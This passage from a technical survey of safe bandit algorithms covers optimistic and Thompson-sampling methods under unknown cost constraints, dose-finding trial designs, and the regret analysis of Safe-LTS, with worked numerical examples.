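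If the learner plays x_t, some plausible matrix puts its costs within the limits. The true matrix is also plausible, and two plausible matrices can differ on the cost of x_t by at most 2β_t s_t(x_t), so the true cost exceeds the limit by no more than this. A seriously unsafe action must therefore have been very uncertain, and playing it teaches the learner a lot. Similarly, the optimistic value of x_t is at least the true reward of x* and exceeds the true reward of x_t by at most 2β_t s_t(x_t). Summing over rounds gives a bound of order d√T, up to logarithms, on both the regret and the total violation.

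In the two-drug example, a DOSS learner at first gives B at full dose and exceeds the limit by 0.25. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1 per unit dose, it gives a dose of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and exceeds the limit by about 0.06. A pessimistic learner with the same data would give at most 0.25/0.6 = 0.417 and lose about 0.08 in reward. The same uncertainty causes extra side effects for patients under DOSS but a weaker treatment under the pessimistic learner.

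DOSS can therefore have very low regret on polytopes, which are regions with flat sides and finitely many corners. Chen and colleagues give an example with reward x₁ + 2x₂, known limits 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and an unknown limit x₂ ≤ 0.5. The best safe action is (1, 0.5). The corner (1, 1) earns more but exceeds the unknown limit by 0.5, so the learner can play it only while 2β_t s_t is at least 0.5. The squared uncertainties s_t² sum to order log T and β_t² grows like log T, so the learner plays this corner in at most about log² T rounds. After that, it mostly plays points just above (1, 0.5), which add no regret because they earn slightly more than the best safe action.

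Gangrade and colleagues prove that, on polytopes and under mild conditions, DOSS has regret of order log² T and total constraint violation of order √T. The regret is low partly because of how it is defined, since DOSS plays slightly unsafe actions that earn at least as much as x* and so add no regret.

No method can keep both the total reward loss and the total violation logarithmic on every problem. In the one-dimensional example that Gangrade and colleagues use to prove this, the reward equals the dose, the cost limit is 0.25, and the cost per unit dose has one of two nearby values, say 0.495 or 0.505 for a run of ten thousand rounds. The largest safe dose is then about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. If the noise has standard deviation 1, ten thousand measurements at doses near 0.5 estimate the cost per unit dose with a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to tell the two values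 apart. A learner who always gives a dose of 0.5 loses about 50 in reward if the lower value is true and accumulates a violation total of 25 if the higher one is. Choosing other doses reduces one of these losses but increases the other.

### The cost of computing an action

Maximising θ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x) is hard even without unknown constraints. The score is convex in x, so its maximum lies at an extreme point of the action set, but there can be many extreme points to check (a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners) and many local maxima. For general convex action sets the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The same difficulty applies to DOSS, Safe-LUCB's second phase and the enlarged bonus.

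The pessimistic safe set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted actions is also permitted, but the set that DOSS uses is not. Suppose two drugs each have an estimated cost of 0.5 per unit dose, the limit is 0.25, and β_t s_t(x) is 0.3 times the length of x. A full dose of either drug might cost only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so DOSS permits it. Half a dose of each has the same estimated cost but a length of only 0.71, so it costs at least 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29 and DOSS forbids it. The permitted set is a union of many polytopes, and a search that finds the best action in one of them may miss a better action in another. Directional optimism has the same difficulty because its first step searches the same kind of set.

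Some action sets avoid these problems. One example is a set of M line segments starting at x₀, as when a trial gives one of M drugs at an adjustable dose. For such a set, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues needs only a line search on each segment to find the largest safe dose. The score is always highest at one end of a segment, so the learner then compares the ends.

For general convex action sets, the standard relaxation replaces the ellipsoid around θ̂_t with a larger region that has flat sides and 2d corners. The most favourable θ is then always at a corner, so the learner solves one problem with a linear objective for each corner. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, this makes pessimistic methods practical, with 2d programs per round. Each program still contains m second-order cone constraints, which are slower to handle than linear ones. The larger region also raises the regret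 bound by a factor of √d, to order d^(3/2)√T. Linear Thompson sampling has a bound of the same order, so an optimistic method made practical by this relaxation no longer has a better bound.

The relaxation doesn't rescue DOSS. Each of the m rows of the cost matrix also has its own region with 2d corners, and the learner has to try every combination of these with every corner for θ. This gives

2d × (2d)^m = (2d)^(m+1)

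programs per round. With d = 4 and m = 1 there are 8² = 64, which is manageable. With nine drugs and nine side effects, there are 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. A computer that solved a million programs per second would need about 41 days to choose the treatment for one patient.

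## Why is a single posterior sample not enough with finitely many arms?

Thompson sampling avoids the searches that make optimistic methods slow because the learner solves the problem for one random set of parameters at a time. The obvious way to add a constraint is to sample the costs as well as the rewards. Suppose there are finitely many arms, and each play either succeeds or fails and may cause a side effect. The learner keeps two Beta distributions for each arm, one for the success rate and one for the side-effect rate. In each round it samples once from every distribution, rules out the arms whose sampled side-effect rate exceeds the limit, and plays the remaining arm with the highest sampled success rate.

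Chen and colleagues call this attempt "misguided". The rule works if the best safe arm's expected cost is clearly below the limit. If its expected cost equals the limit, the learner wrongly rules out that arm in a constant share of rounds, so regret grows in proportion to T.

### An arm exactly at the limit

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Arm A has an average reward of 0.5 and no cost. Arm B has an average reward of 0.8 and an expected cost of exactly 0.3, so it is safe and the learner should always play it. After 1,000 plays of B with 300 side effects, the posterior for its cost is Beta(301, 701), which is centred on about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.014. About half of the draws exceed 0.3, and each time the learner plays A and loses 0.3 in expected reward. It therefore loses about 0.15 per round on average, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds.

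More data doesn't help. After 100,000 plays the standard deviation is ten times smaller, but half of the draws are still above the limit.

In practice the estimate of B's cost won't be exactly 0.3. If it is one standard deviation too high, the learner rules B out in 84% of rounds, and if it is one standard deviation too low, in 16%. Overestimates last longer than underestimates, because the learner collects little new data on B while it is ruling B out so often. The average loss is therefore, if anything, more than 0.15 per round.

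Drawn rewards don't cause this problem, because the learner compares them with each other. It will also keep switching between two arms with the same average reward, but it loses no reward by doing so. Drawn costs are compared with a fixed limit, and a draw slightly above that limit removes the arm completely. If the learner were choosing an adjustable dose, a drawn cost that was slightly too high would only make the dose slightly too small, but with a finite list it has to fall back on another arm, which may be much worse.

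Chen and colleagues support the claim with this kind of argument and a simulation, but do not prove it. They simulated three arms whose rewards and costs were both 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a cost limit of 0.5. Regret, averaged over 200 runs, grew linearly over 10,000 rounds. When they raised the limit in steps of 0.02, which gave the best safe arm a positive safety margin, regret grew sublinearly. For small margins, regret was roughly proportional to 1/margin².

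The failure therefore depends on the margin. If B's expected cost were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the learner would wrongly rule it out in about 15% of rounds after 100 plays with 25 side effects, but in only about 0.024% after 1,000 plays with 250. (A normal approximation gives 0.013%, but the Beta distribution has a heavier upper tail.)

An arm whose expected cost is very close to the limit causes almost the same trouble as one exactly at the limit, so the problem matters even if exact equality is rare. If B's expected cost were 0.299, the learner would need about 210,000 plays of B before the standard deviation of the draw fell to 0.001, the gap between B's expected cost and the limit. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the learner would do about as badly as if the expected cost were exactly 0.3.

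### Judging safety by a favourable quantile

Chen and colleagues' fix keeps the random draw for rewards but replaces the drawn cost with a low quantile of its posterior, which the cost has only a small probability δ of falling below. The learner rules an arm out only if this quantile exceeds the limit, meaning the arm is almost certainly unsafe. The researchers adapted the idea from BayesUCB, which scores each arm's reward by a high quantile of its posterior. Like DOSS in linear problems, the method is optimistic about safety.

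Suppose by round 1,000 the learner has played B 100 times and seen 30 side effects. With δ = 1/(t + 1), or about 0.1%, the quantile is about 0.17, well below the limit of 0.3, so the learner keeps B on the list. A single draw would remove B about half the time.

The probability δ has to shrink over time. If it stayed at 10%, an unlucky series of side effects could push B's quantile above the limit. The learner would then stop playing B, collect no more data on it and never correct the mistake. If δ keeps shrinking, the quantile of an unplayed arm keeps falling, and the arm eventually returns to the list.

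In their proof, Chen and colleagues use an even smaller value, δ = 1/(√(8n) t ln³ t) for an arm with n plays. They show that the learner wrongly rules out the best safe arm in at most about e(ln ln T + 4) rounds on average, even if the arm is exactly at the limit. This bound is about 17 over 10,000 rounds. In the example, playing A instead of B for 17 rounds would lose about 5 in reward, compared with 1,500 under the single draw.

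They also considered keeping the sampled cost and allowing some slack above the limit. In a preliminary simulation, they set the slack to C√(ln t) posterior standard deviations and tried seven values of C between 1/8 and 8. Regret was linear when C was 1/2 or more, as it was with no slack. They don't know how robust this result is. Choosing the slack well also amounts to designing a confidence bound, so it saves little work compared with an optimistic index.

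The learner can compute a separate quantile for each arm only when there are finitely many arms. In linear problems, it can instead draw several samples per round, which Gangrade and Saligrama interpret as an efficient way to compute the same kind of quantile.

### Four combinations of indices

The learner needs one index for reward and one for safety, and each can be frequentist or Bayesian. Chen and colleagues analyse three of the four combinations:

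- confidence bounds for both reward and safety
- a posterior sample for reward and a confidence bound for safety
- a posterior sample for reward and a posterior quantile for safety

They leave out the combination of a confidence bound for reward with a posterior quantile for safety, but say its analysis would follow naturally from the others.

Their regret measure combines reward and safety. In each round it counts either the reward lost compared with the best safe arm or the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, whichever is larger. A bound on this measure therefore limits both the regret and the violation total. (Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, later measured the two separately.)

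All three combinations have logarithmic bounds. To state them, let

d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which measures how easily data from a coin with success rate a can rule out the rate b. Suppose an arm has average reward r and expected cost s, and the best safe arm has average reward r*. When the safety index is a confidence bound, the learner plays the first arm at most about

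ln T / max{d(r, r*), d(s, c)}

times, ignoring smaller terms. Here d(r, r*) counts as zero unless r is below r*, and d(s, c) counts as zero unless s is above the limit c.

Suppose the example has a third arm with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4. It earns more than B, so only its side effects can rule it out. Since d(0.4, 0.3) is about 0.0226, the learner plays it up to about 410 times in 10,000 rounds, adding up to about 41 to the violation total. If the arm's reward were only 0.6, the learner could also reject it for being ineffective. Since d(0.6, 0.8) is about 0.105, that would take about 88 plays. The fault that is easier to detect therefore limits how often the learner plays an arm that is both unsafe and ineffective. Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making the smaller of the two faults ten times smaller, and regret hardly changed.

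The proven bound is weaker with a posterior quantile for safety because it multiplies d(s, c) by 2/3. The first version of the third arm could then get about 610 plays instead of 410. Chen and colleagues think the extra factor may come from their proof, because the method did better than the others in simulations.

They also prove that, on problems where rewards and side effects are independent, any method that always keeps its number of wrong plays small must play a wrong arm at least about ln T/(d(r, r*) + d(s, c)) times in the long run. A sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so no method can improve on the first two combinations by more than a factor of two. For the arm with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, this lower bound is about 72 plays, compared with the upper bound of 88.

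These bounds are large when the differences between arms are small. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with N arms, all three combinations have regret of order at most √(NT ln T), however small these differences are.

### Simulations with drug-trial data

Chen and colleagues tested the three combinations on data from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug. The arms were a placebo and four doses:

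| Dose | Patients who responded | Patients with infections |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With the limit on infections at 21%, the best safe dose is 75 mg, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe. Over 50,000 rounds and 500 runs, all three methods had an average regret below about 200 and played an unsafe dose fewer than about 800 times. The two methods that sampled rewards did better on average than the one that used confidence bounds, and the sampling method that also used posterior quantiles for safety did best. However, the simulated outcomes were successes and failures, which exactly matches the assumption behind the Beta distributions and may have favoured the Bayesian methods.

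Lowering the limit to 19% makes the 150 mg dose unsafe. This dose is only 1.9 percentage points over the limit, and its response rate is almost the same as the 75 mg dose's, so the learner needs a lot of data to reject it. The main term in the bound on unsafe plays rises from about 81 ln T to about 1,500 ln T, or from about 880 to 16,000 over 50,000 rounds. Most of these plays would exceed the limit only slightly, so the total violation would grow much less than the number of unsafe rounds.

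The best-performing version used δ = 1/(t + 1), which is larger than the value in the proof. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared the two values on a problem whose best safe arm was exactly at the limit. The larger value gave lower regret on average but produced a few extreme runs, one with a regret of about 2,100. Every wrong arm added 0.1 to the regret per round, so the learner in that run must have played wrong arms in about 21,000 of the 50,000 rounds. In a real trial, the risk of such a run might matter more than a slightly lower average regret.

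They also tested methods designed to satisfy the limit only on average over a random choice of arm. In one problem, the best safe arm had a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5, exactly at the limit. The method with confidence bounds for both reward and safety played unsafe arms about 550 times in 50,000 rounds, while the methods designed to limit only the average cost did so at least 8,000 times.

### Thompson sampling in dose-finding trials

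Early clinical trials must also balance learning against safety, but with a few dozen patients instead of thousands of rounds. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) study how Thompson sampling could choose the doses in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*. A phase I cancer trial usually looks for the maximum tolerated dose, which they define as the dose whose probability of toxicity is closest to a target, typically between 20% and 35%.

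A single posterior sample is enough for this goal. The learner draws a toxicity for each dose and gives the dose whose draw is closest to the target, so a draw slightly above the target doesn't rule a dose out. If the best dose is exactly at the target, its draws converge to the target as data accumulate, while the other doses' draws don't. Aziz and colleagues prove that with independent uniform priors, the expected number of patients who receive a wrong dose grows only logarithmically, at the lowest rate possible for large trials.

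They chose Thompson sampling partly because it adapts easily to the goal of being close to a target. An optimistic method needs a most favourable plausible value for each dose, but there is no obvious choice when several confidence intervals contain the target.

The theorem is of little use for a real trial, because with so few patients the bound on the probability of recommending a wrong dose is larger than 1. Aziz and colleagues therefore simulated trials with six doses, 36 patients and a target toxicity of 30%. They ran 2,000 trials for each of nine scenarios with different toxicities. All the Thompson sampling designs used groups of three patients, started at the lowest dose and increased it until the first toxic reaction.

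With independent priors, Thompson sampling recommended the correct dose in only about 26% of trials on average, compared with 17% for a random guess. The other versions use a logistic curve in which toxicity rises with the dose, so that each patient's reaction provides information about all six doses. Two of these versions also restrict the draw:

- TS(ε) redraws, up to 50 times, until the estimated toxicity of the chosen dose is within 5 percentage points of that of the dose that looks best.
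- TS_A never skips an untested dose. It also excludes any dose that has a posterior probability above 80% of being more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose.

The main comparison was with the continual reassessment method (CRM), a greedy design that uses the same logistic curve but always gives the dose that looks best. In one scenario, the six toxicities were 5%, 12%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 50%, so the fourth dose was correct:

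| Design | Trials that recommended the correct dose | Patients given a higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Thompson sampling, logistic curve | 47.2% | 33.2% |
| TS(ε) | 51.5% | 26.0% |
| TS_A | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| Thompson sampling, independent priors | 20.2% | 29.2% |

TS_A gave about 6 of the 36 patients too high a dose, compared with about 10 under CRM, and it overdosed fewer patients in all eight scenarios where overdosing was possible. However, it recommended the correct dose less often.

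The results for recommendations are less clear. TS_A recommended the correct dose more often than CRM in five of the nine scenarios, but two of those wins were by only 0.1 percentage points, well within simulation error, and three of its losses were by more than 7 points. On average, TS_A was correct in about 54% of trials, compared with 56% for CRM. The argument for using it in phase I trials is therefore that patients in the trial are treated better.

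In the scenario above, unrestricted Thompson sampling gave the highest dose to 20.7% of patients but the second-highest to only 12.5%. This is probably because the posterior is very wide early in the trial, so a single draw often suggests an extreme dose. Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, also notes that posterior samples vary too much in such small trials and considers a restricted version and a greedy one as alternatives.

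### Trials that measure toxicity and efficacy

Some newer cancer drugs stop becoming more effective above a certain dose. The goal is then to find the lowest dose that achieves the highest efficacy among doses with acceptable toxicity. Toxicity again has a fixed limit, which Aziz and colleagues set at 35%. They simulated 13 scenarios with 60 patients each and compared their designs with MTA-RA, an earlier design that also chooses doses partly at random.

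In this setting, TS_A excludes a dose if the posterior probability that its toxicity exceeds 35% is above 90%. Equivalently, it requires the 10% posterior quantile of the dose's toxicity to be at most 35%, so the rule is a posterior-quantile index with a fixed δ. A fixed δ could permanently exclude a good arm in a long run, but this matters less with only 60 patients. TS_A also drops doses that look ineffective, and it never skips an untested dose.

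In the six scenarios where efficacy levelled off at an acceptable toxicity, TS_A recommended the correct dose more often than MTA-RA in five. In the other, it recommended the correct dose in 37.5% of trials, compared with 50.3% for MTA-RA. TS_A also gave fewer patients a dose above the toxicity limit. In a scenario where the most effective doses were too toxic, it gave those doses to 11% of patients, compared with 39% under MTA-RA. When every dose was too toxic, TS_A stopped the trial early in 99.5% of runs and MTA-RA in 90.1%.

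Two of the scenarios show what can happen when the best dose is at the limit. The efficacies are the same in both, but the correct dose has a toxicity of 25% in the first and exactly 35% in the second, and the next dose down is also more toxic in the second. The share of correct recommendations fell from 40.0% in the first scenario to 22.4% in the second for unrestricted Thompson sampling and from 30.6% to 14.2% for TS_A, but only from 25.9% to 24.6% for MTA-RA. These results don't isolate the single-sample problem, because the final recommendation uses posterior averages instead of a draw, and the estimate for a dose with a true toxicity of exactly 35% will also be above the limit about half the time.

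## How can Thompson sampling avoid violations in every round?

If the learner samples the costs, a draw that is too high can rule out a good arm, and one that is too low can lead to an unsafe action, which hard enforcement doesn't allow. Safe-LTS (safe linear Thompson sampling), the method of Moradipari and colleagues, therefore samples only the reward vector θ. The learner plays the action with the highest sampled reward in the pessimistic safe set. The confidence ellipsoid around the estimated costs ensures safety, and the draw only determines which action in that set the learner plays.

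The pessimistic safe set usually leaves out the best action, at least at first. In a linear problem the learner can play a scaled-down version of that action, but this version earns less, so a draw must be more extreme to be optimistic. The main result about Safe-LTS is how much extra noise makes up for this.

### The algorithm and its safety guarantee

In each round t, the learner takes five steps:

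1. It computes the least-squares estimates θ̂_t and μ̂_t, both with the same data matrix V_t.
2. It draws a random vector η_t and forms the posterior sample θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t.
3. It finds the pessimistic safe set, which contains every action with μ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x) ≤ c.
4. It plays the action in this set with the largest θ̃_tᵀx.
5. It observes a noisy reward and a noisy measurement of the cost.

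This algorithm differs from ordinary linear Thompson sampling only in step 3, the cost measurements, and the wider distribution from which it draws η_t.

Moradipari and colleagues assume that every action has length at most L, that θ and μ each have length at most S, and that the noise in both measurements has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The zero vector must be an available action, and the limit c must be positive, so the learner starts with a safe action whose margin is c. The learner must also be able to scale any action down towards zero. They assume a convex action set in the 2019 version of the paper, but only a star-convex one in the 2021 journal version.

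The first action is safe because, with no data, the test permits only actions of length c/S or less. After that, the learner violates the limit only if the ellipsoid doesn't contain the true μ. Moradipari and colleagues allow a probability of δ/(6T) for this in each round, which adds up to at most δ/6 over the whole run. The guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution of η_t, so a learner with far too much noise, or none, would be just as safe, though its regret might be much higher.

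Sampling also makes the action easier to compute. Once the learner has drawn θ̃_t, the objective is linear. If the original action set is convex, the safe set is too, so the learner solves one convex program per round, while the relaxed optimistic methods solve 2d. Gangrade and Saligrama describe Safe-LTS as the only earlier method for hard enforcement that needs just one. The program still has the same second-order cone constraints as theirs.

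### How much extra noise makes up for caution

A draw is optimistic if the action it selects, x_t, has a sampled reward θ̃_tᵀx_t at least as large as the true reward of the best safe action, x*. Without safety constraints, η_t only has to reach 1 in a particular direction for the draw to be optimistic. Because x* may fail the pessimistic test, Moradipari and colleagues compare the learner's choice with ρx*, a shrunken version of x* that is certain to pass.

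Assume that the ellipsoids contain the true parameters, and write u for β_t s_t(x*), the largest possible error in the estimated reward or cost of x*. As in Pacchiano and colleagues' argument for an enlarged bonus, the highest plausible cost of x* is at most c + 2u, so ρx* passes the test if

ρ = c/(c + 2u).

The learner plays the best action for its sample, so θ̃_tᵀx_t is at least ρθ̃_tᵀx*. The draw is therefore optimistic whenever θ̃_tᵀx* is at least θᵀx*/ρ, which equals

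θᵀx* + 2uθᵀx*/c.

The second term is the extra reward that the sample has to promise because the learner can play only a fraction of x*.

The sampled reward of x* is its estimated reward plus u·wᵀη_t, where w is the vector V_t^(−1/2)x* rescaled to length 1. The estimated reward may be as low as θᵀx* − u. In that case u·wᵀη_t has to cover both the error u and the extra reward 2uθᵀx*/c. Dividing by u gives the condition

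wᵀη_t ≥ 1 + 2θᵀx*/c.

The learner doesn't know θᵀx*, but it can't exceed LS. The noise is therefore large enough if, in every direction, it reaches

1 + 2LS/c

with at least some constant probability p. Gaussian noise whose entries have this number as their standard deviation does so about 16% of the time, the same as standard Gaussian noise in the unconstrained problem. (The 2019 version gives this number as the variance, which is too small. With LS/c = 2, the probability would be only about 1.3%. The journal version squares it.)

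The uncertainty u cancels because both the shrinking and the random perturbation are proportional to u. The enlarged bonus of Pacchiano and colleagues works for the same reason. If their safe action is the zero vector, with no reward and a margin of c, their multiplier is 1 + 2/c, which is the same expression with LS = 1.

Moradipari and colleagues stress that the cancellation removes the need for a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of V_t, which is hard to prove for a method that chooses its actions by reward. Safe-LTS therefore needs neither Safe-LUCB's initial exploration phase nor the safety margin of the best action.

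### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an action is a dose between 0 and 1, and both the reward and the cost equal the dose, so θ = μ = 1. If the cost limit is 0.5, the best safe dose is 0.5, which earns a reward of 0.5. The learner's estimates of θ and μ could each be off by 0.5.

In the worst case, the learner overestimates the cost as 1.5 per unit dose and underestimates the reward as 0.5 per unit dose. The highest plausible cost is then 2 per unit dose, so the safe set ends at a dose of 0.25. For the sample to be optimistic, the sampled reward at that dose must be at least 0.5, or 2 per unit dose. The sampled reward per unit dose is 0.5 + 0.5η, so η must be at least 3. If the learner knew the true safe set, it could play a dose of 0.5, so the sampled reward would only need to be 1 per unit dose, and η would only need to reach 1.

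A standard normal draw reaches 3 in about 0.13% of rounds. Tripling its standard deviation brings this back to about 16%. With L = S = 1, the general bound gives a threshold of 5 here instead of 3, because it uses the largest possible reward, 1, in place of the best action's true reward, 0.5. A learner following that bound would use a standard deviation of 5 and draw an optimistic sample in about 27% of rounds.

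These thresholds protect against the worst errors. If both estimates were correct, the safe set would end at 0.33 and η would only have to reach 1, even with the same confidence width. Confidence widths have to hold with high probability in all rounds, so usually the actual errors are much smaller than the widths and less noise would be enough.

The example explains the size of the noise but not its purpose, because in one dimension the learner has no choice of direction to explore. It gives the largest dose it knows is safe whenever the sampled reward is positive, so extra noise only does harm. In the worst case above, the sample is negative in 16% of rounds with standard noise and 37% with triple noise, and in those rounds the learner gives a dose of zero and learns nothing.

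### What the noise does with two drugs

The noise helps when caution makes a promising option look worse than a familiar one. In the earlier two-drug example, an optimistic learner with an ordinary bonus kept playing A, which earned 0.4, and never tried B. It estimated that B had a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5 per unit dose, but each estimate could be off by 0.5. B's cost could therefore be as high as 1 per unit dose, so the largest dose certain to stay within the cost limit of 0.25 was 0.25.

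A Safe-LTS learner with standard Gaussian noise η would sometimes try B. It plays B when the sampled reward for a dose of 0.25 exceeds 0.4, or 1.6 per unit dose. The sampled reward per unit dose is 1 + 0.5η, so η must exceed 1.2, which happens in about 11.5% of rounds. More uncertainty about B makes this less likely. If the errors could be w per unit dose, η would have to exceed 1.6 − 0.2/w. This threshold never exceeds 1.6, so the learner tries B in at least 5.5% of rounds, however large w is. Every trial measures both the reward and the cost of B, which reduces w and raises the permitted dose. Progress is slow at first because a quarter dose adds only a sixteenth as much to V_t as a full dose.

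Standard noise isn't enough if the estimates are as wrong as the confidence region allows. Suppose the learner estimates B's reward as 0.5 and its cost as 1 per unit dose. The permitted dose is then about 0.17, and the learner tries B only when η exceeds 3.8, which happens about once in 14,000 rounds. With S = 1.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 9.8, which raises the chance of trying B to about 35% in the worst case and 45% with correct estimates.

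The larger noise used in the theory guards against bad early estimates, but it keeps lowering the learner's reward long after the estimates have improved. Suppose the possible error has fallen to 0.05, so that the learner can give a dose of about 0.45. B then gives a reward of about 0.45, compared with 0.4 for A. With correct estimates, the learner wrongly chooses A in less than 1% of rounds under standard noise, but in about 40% when the standard deviation is 9.8.

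### The regret bound

The lemma shows that a draw is optimistic often enough, but the learner still loses reward in the other rounds. Moradipari and colleagues bound this loss by comparing the learner's draw with other draws it could have made in the same round.

Let θ′ be an optimistic draw and x′ the action it selects. The safe set doesn't depend on the draw, so x′ is also available to the learner when it draws θ̃_t, and the action it actually plays has a sampled reward of at least θ̃_tᵀx′. The true reward of x* is at most θ′ᵀx′. The first part of the regret, θᵀx* − θ̃_tᵀx_t, is therefore at most (θ′ − θ̃_t)ᵀx′. With high probability both draws lie within a distance γ_t of the estimate, measured in the same way as the ellipsoid. The loss is then at most 2γ_t s_t(x′). For Gaussian noise,

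γ_t = β_t (1 + 2LS/c) √(2d ln(2d/δ′)),  with δ′ = δ/(6T).

This holds for every such optimistic draw, so it also holds on average. After the proof removes the few that land too far away, these draws still make up at least a fraction p/2 of all draws, so their average uncertainty is at most 2/p times the average over all draws. The loss in each round is therefore at most 4γ_t/p times the expected uncertainty of the action the learner plays, and the uncertainties of the played actions add up to order √T.

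A simpler sketch of the proof compares each round with the most recent optimistic one. It assumes that the action from the earlier round is still in the safe set, which may be false because new data can raise that action's estimated cost. The full proof avoids this assumption by comparing draws within a single round.

With λ ≥ 1 and probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret is at most

[β_T + γ_T(1 + 4/p)] √(2dT ln(1 + TL²/λ)) + (4γ_T/p) √((8TL²/λ) ln(4/δ)).

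The second term covers the difference between the expected uncertainties and those of the actions played. Since β_T is of order √d and γ_T of order d, the bound is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, which matches linear Thompson sampling without safety constraints. The bound also holds when the best action is exactly at the limit, where the analysis of Safe-LUCB gives only a bound of order T^(2/3).

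The price of safety is in the factor 1 + 2LS/c, which multiplies γ_T and so nearly the whole bound. Gangrade and Saligrama list the regret of Safe-LTS with a similar factor,

1 + (reward gap of the known safe action)/(its safety margin),

where the reward gap is the amount by which the safe action earns less than x*. For the zero vector, this is 1 + θᵀx*/c. Apart from the 2, it is the lemma's threshold before LS replaces the true reward.

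The bound describes how regret grows, but it is far too large to predict the regret of a realistic run. With d = 2, L = S = λ = 1, c = 0.5, measurement noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2 million after 10,000 rounds. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the actual regret cannot exceed 20,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after hundreds of millions of rounds.

Moradipari and colleagues also apply their proof to a special case of the problem that Amani and colleagues studied, in which the learner never observes the cost. In the special case, the limit applies to the reward itself, so every reward measurement is also a cost measurement. The proof gives regret of order √T without any separate safety data. It doesn't cover the general version, in which a known matrix transforms the vector that determines the reward before it enters the constraint.

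To check the effect of the limit, Moradipari and colleagues simulated a problem with θ = (0.3, 0.8), μ = (0.2, 0.7) and both coordinates of the action between −1 and 1. Over 1,000 rounds, regret increased as the limit fell from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, as the bound suggests. But lowering the limit also changed whether the action with the highest reward, (1, 1), was safe. Its constraint value is 0.9, so it was safe with a margin when the limit was 1, exactly at the limit when that was 0.9, and unsafe at the two lower limits. Meanwhile, the noise multiplier rose from 5 to about 6.7. The simulation can't separate these effects, and they don't claim that their bound precisely captures the influence of the safe set's size.

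### Comparison with a learner that knows the safe set

To measure how much reward Safe-LTS gives up in practice to stay safe, Moradipari and colleagues compared it with an oracle that runs ordinary linear Thompson sampling and knows the true safe set but still has to learn the rewards. They averaged the results over 20 random problems in four dimensions, each with 10,000 rounds. Every coordinate of the action lay between −1 and 1. They drew the entries of θ and μ from a standard normal distribution and the limit uniformly between 0 and 1.

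Safe-LTS had higher regret than the oracle, but they judged the two regrets to be of the same order. They concluded that the safe set expands quickly enough not to exclude good actions for long. The journal version reports the same finding for 20 problems in two dimensions.

This supports the theory, but many of the random problems were probably easy. Without a safety constraint, the best action is the corner of the box where every coordinate has the same sign as the matching entry of θ. The cost of this corner is a sum of four independent standard normal numbers, some with their signs flipped, so it has mean zero and standard deviation 2. It is below a random limit between 0 and 1 about 60% of the time. In these problems, the constraint doesn't change the best action, which has a positive safety margin, and the learner only has to confirm that the action is safe. The constraint should matter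 in about 8 of the 20 problems, so an average over all 20 is weak evidence of how Safe-LTS does on those 8.

The two learners differ in their knowledge of the safe set, and Safe-LTS also uses wider noise. The reward gap between them therefore includes losses from both a smaller safe set and extra exploration.

### Reducing the noise over time

Moradipari and colleagues suspected that Safe-LTS doesn't need the extra noise throughout the run. Early on, the learner can play only small actions, so a sample has to promise a very high reward per unit to be optimistic. As the safe set grows towards its true size, they argued, the requirement should approach that of the unconstrained problem. They therefore tried a threshold that falls linearly over the run:

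k(t) = (1 + 2LS/c)(1 − t/T).

In the comparison with the oracle, this version had lower regret than Safe-LTS with constant noise. The paper gives no regret bound for it and leaves the theory to future work. This version is just as safe, since the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the noise.

The lemma supports their intuition only when the best action has a positive safety margin. Once 2u is no larger than this margin, x* passes the pessimistic test without shrinking, and the threshold drops to 1. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the largest available dose were 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.1. This dose would be certain to pass the test once the possible error in μ fell to 0.125 or less, and standard noise would be enough from then on.

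If the best action is exactly at the limit, the worst-case threshold never falls. In the original example with a possible error of w instead of 0.5, the safe set ends at 0.5/(1 + 2w) in the worst case. The sample, 1 − w + wη, has to reach 1 + 2w, so η must reach 3 whether w is 0.5 or 0.005. As w shrinks, the safe set gets closer to the true one, but the spread of the sample shrinks just as fast. Reducing the noise then relies on the estimates being better than the worst case. They usually will be, but the experiment was a favourable test of reduced noise, because the best action probably had a positive margin in most of the random problems.

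The schedule also reduces the noise more than the intuition behind it justifies. If the multiplier starts at 5, it falls below 1 after 80% of the run and reaches zero at the end, although even the unconstrained theory requires it to be at least 1 in every round. The journal version instead reduces the variance, starting from the square of the initial multiplier, which keeps the standard deviation above 1 for the first 96% of the run. In both versions, the learner has to know T in advance, and the noise depends on the round number rather than on how much the learner has learned. A schedule based on the remaining uncertainty about promising actions would fit the argument better, but neither version tests one.

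Gangrade and Saligrama give similar practical advice for linear Thompson sampling in general. They write that noise well below the theoretical level usually gives much lower regret, although there are known exceptions. In Safe-LTS, such an exception would reduce the reward but wouldn't make violations more likely.

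## What changes when the constraints are sampled as well as the rewards?

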